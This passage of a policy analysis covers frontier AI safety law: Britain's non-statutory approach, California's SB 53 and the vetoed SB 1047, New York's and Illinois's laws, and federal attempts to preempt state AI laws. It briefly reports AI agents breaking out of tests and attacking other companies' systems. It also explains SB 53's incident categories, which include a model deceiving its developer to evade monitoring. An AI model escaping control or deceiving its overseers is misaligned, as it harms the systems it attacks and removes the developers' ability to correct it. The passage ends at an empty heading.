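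The AI principles have no statutory force. The white paper suggested that Parliament might later require regulators to have regard to them, but Parliament has not done so. The law requires regulators to consider growth, but it does not require them to consider the AI safety principle unless their own legislation does. Most have safety or consumer protection duties, so the imbalance matters most for risks that fall outside every regulator's field, such as a developer losing control of a model.

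The financial sector is content with the arrangement. *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK of a plan the government commissioned, reports that the current principles-based approach works well and should stay. The plan does propose assessing critical AI and cloud providers under a regime for important suppliers to finance, which already covers cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. This proposal might eventually extend the regime to frontier developers.

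In September 2026 the government still had no AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence, which had little chance of passing without government support, and a call from Parliament's human rights committee for new legislation. By October the government had also resisted proposals for a single regulator for cyber resilience, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

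The government changed course partly because AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other companies' systems that summer. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that he had offered no new powers, timetable or obligations for developers. On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

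Accounts of the amendment differ. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. Miller's *Cyber security*, written after MPs had debated the bill in November, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* is closer to Miller's reading and adds that detailed rules will follow consultation. Much of the clause's strength will therefore depend on decisions ministers make later, when developers can lobby them.

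Smith's competitiveness argument also differs from the City's. Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own to lose, so she warns about losing access to models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. If strict enforcement raised the British figure, British companies and cyber defenders would have to manage with older models. An American developer could withhold a model from Britain and lose much less than a bank that gave up its London business.

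On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human control. He had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how developers manage risks. For the moment he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with testing. The announcement promised to pass the cyber bill but included no general AI bill, so a company would still not break British law merely by breaking its own published safety framework.

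## AI safety framework laws and the argument of a race, 2024 to 2025

Three American states have begun to hold AI companies to their published safety frameworks, which Britain has not done. California passed its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. Meanwhile, the federal government and much of the industry warned that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead in AI.

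### The race argument

People who want lighter AI rules often begin with national security. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan has a chapter on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and recommends that the Commerce Department check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. On this view, a rule that delays American developers by six months shortens the country's lead over China by the same amount.

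Vice President JD Vance had made much the same case at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He told the audience that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also warned other governments against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes, as some had done with cameras and 5G equipment.

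A second claim is that many separate state laws slow companies down. A developer usually releases one model for the whole country, so the strictest state may set the rule for everybody. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accused legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on the rest of the country. *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, published in the Stanford Review, a student publication, counted over 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, of which about 11% became law. The OCC had made the same case for uniform rules when it exempted national banks from state lending laws.

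Developers can also leave a jurisdiction or withhold their products from it. OpenAI wrote to a California state senator in August 2024 that his safety bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. In Paris, Vance pointed to small firms that had blocked European users to avoid the cost of EU privacy law. He also predicted that the United States would receive over half of the roughly $700 billion spent on AI worldwide in 2028, and credited its "open regulatory environment" for its share of investment.

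Vance also raised the problem of regulatory capture, arguing that the loudest demands for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market and that politicians should ask whom a proposed safety rule would benefit. Business groups welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance for moving the discussion away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue, and R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called the speech a rejection of Europe's precautionary style of regulation.

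The Action Plan turned the argument into recommendations for officials. It advised federal agencies that distribute AI funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also recommended reviewing every Federal Trade Commission investigation opened under President Biden to ensure that none relied on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation", and seeking to change or set aside past orders that imposed such a burden. The recommendations on the commission go further than British ministers' public criticism of the FSA, which concerned general policy and not individual cases.

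The plan accepted that states could pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define "prudent," so a state official reading it in July 2025 could not tell whether a law about published safety frameworks would qualify.

### Replies to it, and what evidence could settle

The most direct reply to the race argument is that framework laws add little burden because they mostly require what companies already do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes this point, and California's legislature wrote it into the findings at the start of SB 53. The reply is only partly convincing, because a company that can be penalized for breaking a promise will ask its lawyers to review the promise, and may then promise less or test more slowly.

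On the complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes state legislators as converging on one idea, the published safety framework, including in a Massachusetts bill and a Michigan bill sponsored by a Republican. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* notes that states have led on AI legislation for five years, so the complaint comes late. The count of a thousand bills is also a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, since most of the bills concern other subjects, such as faked images.

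Moving offices out of California would not help a developer much in avoiding the state's AI safety rules. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the 2024 bill would have covered any company doing business in California whose models were large enough, wherever it had its headquarters. SB 53 does not exempt developers based elsewhere either. A developer would have to give up its Californian customers to avoid these rules, which would cost much more than moving a few hundred engineers to Texas. The state could still lose the engineers' income tax if they moved.

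Security can also be a reason to regulate AI. A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gains the model without the cost of building it, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, reported that China was pressing for control of AI at home while promoting open-source models abroad, so the contrast between a cautious West and an unregulated China is too simple. China also signed the Paris summit's declaration on responsible AI, as more than 60 countries did, but the United States did not.

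Researchers can test parts of the race argument. They can count the staff and money that compliance requires, record whether developers move or withhold models from a state, and compare the time between releases before and after a law takes effect. But the effects of SB 53 are harder to isolate than those of the OCC's 2004 rule, which exempted some lenders from state law and left others under it. Every major developer sells in California, so there is no obvious comparison group.

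Vance's investment figures have a similar problem. American developers might attract money because of light regulation, or because of the country's chips, universities and capital markets. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom attributed California's lead to research, education, the workforce and intellectual freedom.

The claim about China is the hardest to test. Analysts can measure the gap between American and Chinese models, but they could hardly attribute a change of a few months to a Californian disclosure rule. Nobody can know in advance whether a short lead would bring a lasting military advantage. A regulator therefore can't refute the claim, and would take the blame if it turned out to be true.

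### The veto of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and at least $100 million to train, as well as versions that others had spent $10 million or more modifying. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the attorney general, keep the ability to shut down models they controlled, and accept liability if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly opposed the bill, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Their opposition is hard to reconcile with Vance's later claim that incumbents want regulation.

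In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

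Newsom made little use of the race argument in his veto message on SB 1047. He mentioned neither China nor any company's threat to leave. He rejected the idea that California had no role in national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". But he introduced his reasons by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public.

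Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 implied that a law should cover more models, but SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. If scope had been the real obstacle, SB 53 should have been just as unacceptable. The changes that made the difference were to developers' duties and the penalties they faced.

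### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, June 2025), proposed an approach its supporters call "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims.

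*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends this approach. It argues that acting early may lock in bad policy while waiting may leave people exposed, so a law that mainly produces evidence is a sensible start. One contributor to the report co-led the 2025 working group and now works at Anthropic, and another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

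In July 2025, days after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53, then a smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the final bill adopted key elements of the experts' report. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September, by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

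The two texts differ most where a developer might have lost a release or a large sum of money.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it, send it to the attorney general | Write it, follow it, publish it |
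| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | Developer must describe how it uses third parties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
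| Providers of computing power | Had duties of their own | No duties |

SB 1047's penalties, set as a percentage of training compute cost, would have applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the SB 53 cap.

How much California gave up in moving from SB 1047 to SB 53 depends on what one thought SB 1047 was for. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who regretted the veto, argued that the bill mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53 kept those requirements. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the law's safety and liability provisions. The lobbying, the governor's concern for a valuable industry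 and the experts' preference for gathering evidence all pushed toward a weaker law, so the texts alone can't show which mattered most.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company that used 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold. A "large" frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

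Large developers must publish a framework describing how they handle ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require any particular test.

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

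A large developer can change its framework at any time. It must review the framework once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or judge whether the new framework is as safe as the old one.

Suppose a company's framework promises an outside test before every release, and the tester is running late. The company deletes the promise on 1 March and releases the model without the test on 2 March. SB 53 gives it until 31 March to publish the change. An enforcer who discovered the missing test on 10 March would have to argue that the published version was still binding, and SB 53 doesn't settle which version binds the company during that period.

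The law penalises a large developer for:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the violation of making false statements. A company that fails to follow its framework has broken the law even if it honestly believed it was complying. The summary of penalties in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) leaves out failure to comply with a framework, which is the most novel penalized violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

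### Incidents and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers, causing $10 million in damage but hurting nobody, the incident would fall outside the definition unless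 the model had also deceived its developer in this way.

These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summary that the office must publish from January 2027 will not include names. Outsiders will therefore have trouble telling whether a particular company reported an incident or whether anybody acted on it.

Employees can partly fill that gap. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who manage critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the state. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by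 clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### The penalty cap in minutes of revenue

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in that amount in 17.5 hours. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, a rate at which $1 million in revenue takes about eight minutes.

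The attorney general could multiply the penalty by alleging several violations, but the law has no rule for counting them. A skipped test might count as one violation, or as one for each model released without it. Even 50 maximum penalties would cost a company of Anthropic's size less than seven hours of revenue.

A low cap could make cases easier to bring. In Posner's model, the defendant's spending rises with what it stands to lose, so a company facing a $1 million penalty might settle a case it would fight for years if the penalty were $100 million. But a court ruling that a developer had lied about safety could drive away its customers and help other people sue it. A company that feared this would spend far more than $1 million on legal fees to avoid such a ruling.

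### New York and Illinois

New York similarly narrowed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban on releases, follows California's text closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

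| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Oversight body | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Time to report most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |

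New York's higher penalty equals 24 minutes of revenue at the same $65 billion a year. The new office may matter more than the penalty, because officials who only oversee AI developers are more likely to notice a broken promise than an emergency agency that also handles wildfires and earthquakes.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that Illinois is the only American jurisdiction to require an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. He sees the three state laws as apparently coordinated.

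An audit is a cheaper way for an enforcer to learn about a breach. It also leaves a written record, so an official who ignored a critical audit would have more to explain than one who had never looked. Auditors who depend on developers' fees may be lenient with them, as banking departments funded by bank fees have sometimes been with banks.

Illinois added this duty a year after the Action Plan threatened states with the loss of federal money, so the race argument did not stop every legislature from going further. Some conservatives also accept this kind of law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

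### What the laws leave to the enforcer

Some duties in SB 53 are close to bright-line rules. It is easy to check whether a company has posted its framework on its website and whether it published a transparency report by the release date. In the threshold test, cases over these duties have a high chance of winning, so an attorney general can bring them with little fear of embarrassment.

Deciding whether a company has breached the framework itself takes far more judgement, and how much depends on how the company worded it. A court can check whether a company kept a promise that "two outside laboratories will test every model before release". If the company promises to "consider external input where appropriate", the attorney general would have to prove that the input was appropriate and that nobody considered it. Under the threshold test, competitiveness pressure is more likely to stop a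 case over the vaguer promise.

SB 53 also lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must explain the redactions where possible and keep the originals for five years. The law gives the state no special right to inspect developers' records, so the attorney general would have to rely on the office's general investigative powers.

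The law doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the attorney general, who is responsible for enforcement. The office may pass them to appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A cautious official could therefore lawfully withhold a report from the attorney general.

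SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A developer that sells to the military could therefore raise its contract as a defence, and the attorney general would have to spend time and money answering that defence before addressing safety.

Neither the governor nor the president can dismiss California's attorney general, who decides whether to sue under SB 53, because voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. The chairs of the FSA and the CMA lacked this protection. But an elected official still has to think about donors, jobs and the state's tax revenue. SB 53 also sets no deadline for opening a case and requires no explanation for declining one.

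## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, May 2025 to December 2026

The president cannot dismiss California's attorney general, but Congress can override the law that the attorney general enforces. Since May 2025, President Trump and his allies have tried to override state AI laws through Congress, federal agencies and the courts. None of these attempts has yet had the legal effect of the OCC's 2004 rule on mortgage lending, but even an unsuccessful attempt can make an enforcer doubt that a case will survive.

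| Attempt | Date | Legal form | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | May to July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | The Senate removed it |
| Renewed attempt in Congress | Late 2025 | Proposed addition to the annual defence bill | Failed |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | Instructions to federal agencies | In force |
| White House framework | March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress | Congress has not enacted it |
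| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Discussion draft | Sponsors divided it into separate bills |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement | July 2026 | Draft open to public comment | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | House bill | In committee, under revision |

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium might have left state attorneys general with no AI law to sue under until 2035, even if they had proof of a dangerous breach. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so all but one Republican senator voted against a measure their party had justified by the race with China. The margin probably overstates the opposition, since senators often join the winning side once they can see the result. Supporters of preemption tried again within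 months through the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. The order describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that American companies can win only if they are free of "cumbersome regulation". An executive order binds federal agencies, not states. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, state AI laws stay in effect until the state changes them, federal law preempts them or a court strikes them down.

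The order therefore relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. It directed the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose the part of their funding from BEAD, a federal broadband programme, that is not meant for building networks.

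Another clause required federal agencies to determine whether they could reserve discretionary grants for states that either had no conflicting AI law or signed "a binding agreement" not to enforce theirs while the grant lasted. In the threshold test, a grant that the state would forfeit adds to L, the political loss from bringing a case. Other parts of the state government would lose the money, and their officials might then ask the attorney general not to bring the case. It isn't obvious, however, that a state agency applying for a grant could sign away the powers of a separately elected attorney general.

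SB 53 was a plausible target because most of its duties involve disclosure, and the order directed Commerce to look for laws that violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose or report information. The administration promised that its planned legislation would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI, but it made no such promise about laws on catastrophic risk. The order named only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

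Commerce's list was due on 11 March 2026, but the department had not published it by 29 April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). Under the order, a state could lose broadband money only for a law on the list, and the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard only after Commerce published the list. Without the list, officials in California could not tell whether SB 53 was at risk. That uncertainty may have made them cautious at first, but the missed deadline made the threat less credible.

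### The White House framework and the FTC's draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It has no force unless Congress acts on it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, supported the idea, and its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue, which the economist attributed to faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

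The executive order had also told the FTC to explain when the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, overrides state AI laws. The administration argues that a state law requiring a company to alter its AI model's truthful answers would force the company to deceive its customers, so the federal ban must prevail. On 1 July, almost four months late, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the draft's conclusion that a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

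A policy statement explains how an agency interprets its statute, and courts can disagree. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The draft also used as an example a Colorado law that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, it would be hard to apply to SB 53, which requires companies to publish safety documents but doesn't dictate their models' answers.

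### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could give preemption full legal force. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft came days after Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

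Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" under the draft. Critics saw little difference between this and abolishing the laws. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to strike down state measures.

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 23 July they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill closely resembles SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also requires published frameworks and incident reports (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

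The bill also goes further than SB 53. A Commerce official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers would undergo annual independent compliance audits. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's heavier duties would apply to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending, both counted over three years. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would therefore have to publish a framework, although it falls below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million.

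Section 9 of the July version barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. In exchange, the bill offered states a role in enforcement, whereas the OCC offered them nothing comparable when it displaced their mortgage laws. A state attorney general could opt in to the federal scheme, receive developers' reports and sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day breach could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if the court counted it as one violation.

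According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors had also narrowed the preemption since June, which won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. On 19 November Trahan published a summary that narrowed it again to floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws stand.

Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours but requires no audit, while federal law requires an audit but allows 15 days for reports. The state keeps its deadline if a court compares the laws duty by duty, but could lose it if the court compares them as a whole. A developer facing a state lawsuit would argue for the whole-law comparison, and the attorney general would have to defeat that argument before reaching the safety question.

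Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and she will have to introduce a new one.

### xAI's lawsuits and the Justice Department

The administration has had more opportunity to act in court, where Elon Musk's company xAI has brought the main cases. In December 2025 xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The district court refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued, and xAI's appeal was pending in April 2026. Of the laws xAI has challenged, AB 2013 is the most like SB 53, because both require developers to publish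 information. The refusal gives California some reason to expect that its disclosure requirements can survive, though it isn't a final ruling.

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and school admissions. The Act required developers and businesses using these systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI alleged that the Act would compel it to change what its chatbot, Grok, says, and that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders, since the Act applied to any system affecting even one resident. xAI also brought vagueness and equal protection claims.

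On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was joining the case with a narrower complaint. It argued that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups while exempting systems designed to increase diversity. A department official tied the lawsuit to "America's success in the AI race". The head of the department's civil rights division called this its first constitutional challenge in an AI case, according to Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle*.

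Cooper and colleagues noticed that the department's announcement did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force, although the lawsuit may well have come from it. In August the department supported xAI again, in a suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's views without making the government a party. In November the department set up another task force, but *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

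Both known federal filings therefore supported lawsuits that xAI had already brought, and neither concerned a frontier safety law. SB 53 appears to have faced no court challenge by early December 2026. The equal protection argument the department used in Colorado does not obviously apply to SB 53. A developer might also hesitate to sue over a law that mostly requires it to keep its own safety promises, since suing would suggest that it wanted to break them.

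### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado's 2024 Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued and 20 days after the Justice Department joined, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement centered on notices to consumers. No court had ruled on either complaint. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), written while the replacement was still a bill, reported that it dropped mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start to January 2027. EPIC criticized the state for removing "many important safety and testing requirements".

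The timing makes Colorado the strongest candidate for a state that federal pressure deterred. Its legislators had failed to agree on amendments for two years, then agreed within weeks of the lawsuit. The approaching start date can't fully explain this, because when an earlier one approached, they had only postponed it.

But Colorado's own leaders had wanted to change the Act since 2024. Polis signed it reluctantly, worried that it would drive away technology companies. He and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had warned that a patchwork of state rules would make it hard to cultivate "a strong technology sector". Technology companies had lobbied against the Act for two years. When the Justice Department joined the case, the Miami Herald (2026) reported that lawmakers expected to introduce reforms within days. Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate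 Colorado AI law* (2026) suggests that xAI's lawsuit reflected concern that reform efforts might not succeed before the Act took effect.

The content of the replacement also suggests that federal pressure was not the only cause. Legislators could have answered the department's complaint by deleting only the diversity exemption and the duty to prevent unintended differences in outcome. Dropping the audits as well addressed businesses' objections to the cost of compliance.

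The lawsuits probably made agreement more urgent and helped people who already wanted a weaker law. They are a less convincing explanation of why Colorado wanted one. Polis's fear of losing technology companies was a form of competitiveness pressure, but it came from within the state and predated Trump's return to office. Colorado is therefore better evidence that competitiveness concerns can weaken an AI law than that federal threats can.

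### A deterred legislature and a deterred enforcer

The replacement is weak evidence of whether Weiser would have enforced the original Act, because the original never came into force. An enforcer came closest to retreating after the Justice Department intervened. According to Cooper and colleagues, xAI agreed to wait for Weiser to write detailed rules before asking for an injunction, and the state agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI until the court ruled on that request.

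Such arrangements are common in litigation. The state avoids an emergency hearing, and the company avoids complying with a law that might not survive. Weiser gave up very little, since he could not enforce the Act before 30 June anyway. He also had doubts about the Act, so he may have seen little benefit in enforcing it (B in the threshold test) even without federal pressure.

The White House put pressure more directly on a Utah bill similar to SB 53. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers above SB 53's computing threshold to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband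 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Many bills die without a letter from the White House, and Utah's senators may have had their own objections. But the administration explicitly demanded this outcome from legislators in its own party, and the bill died. Voters in Fiefia's district didn't punish him for the bill. In June he defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

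Neither of these cases shows that an enforcer was deterred. Showing that would require a law in force, evidence that a company had broken it, and an official who had the power to sue but held back after a threat. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California can provide a real test, and the state sued OpenAI that year.

### States that went ahead

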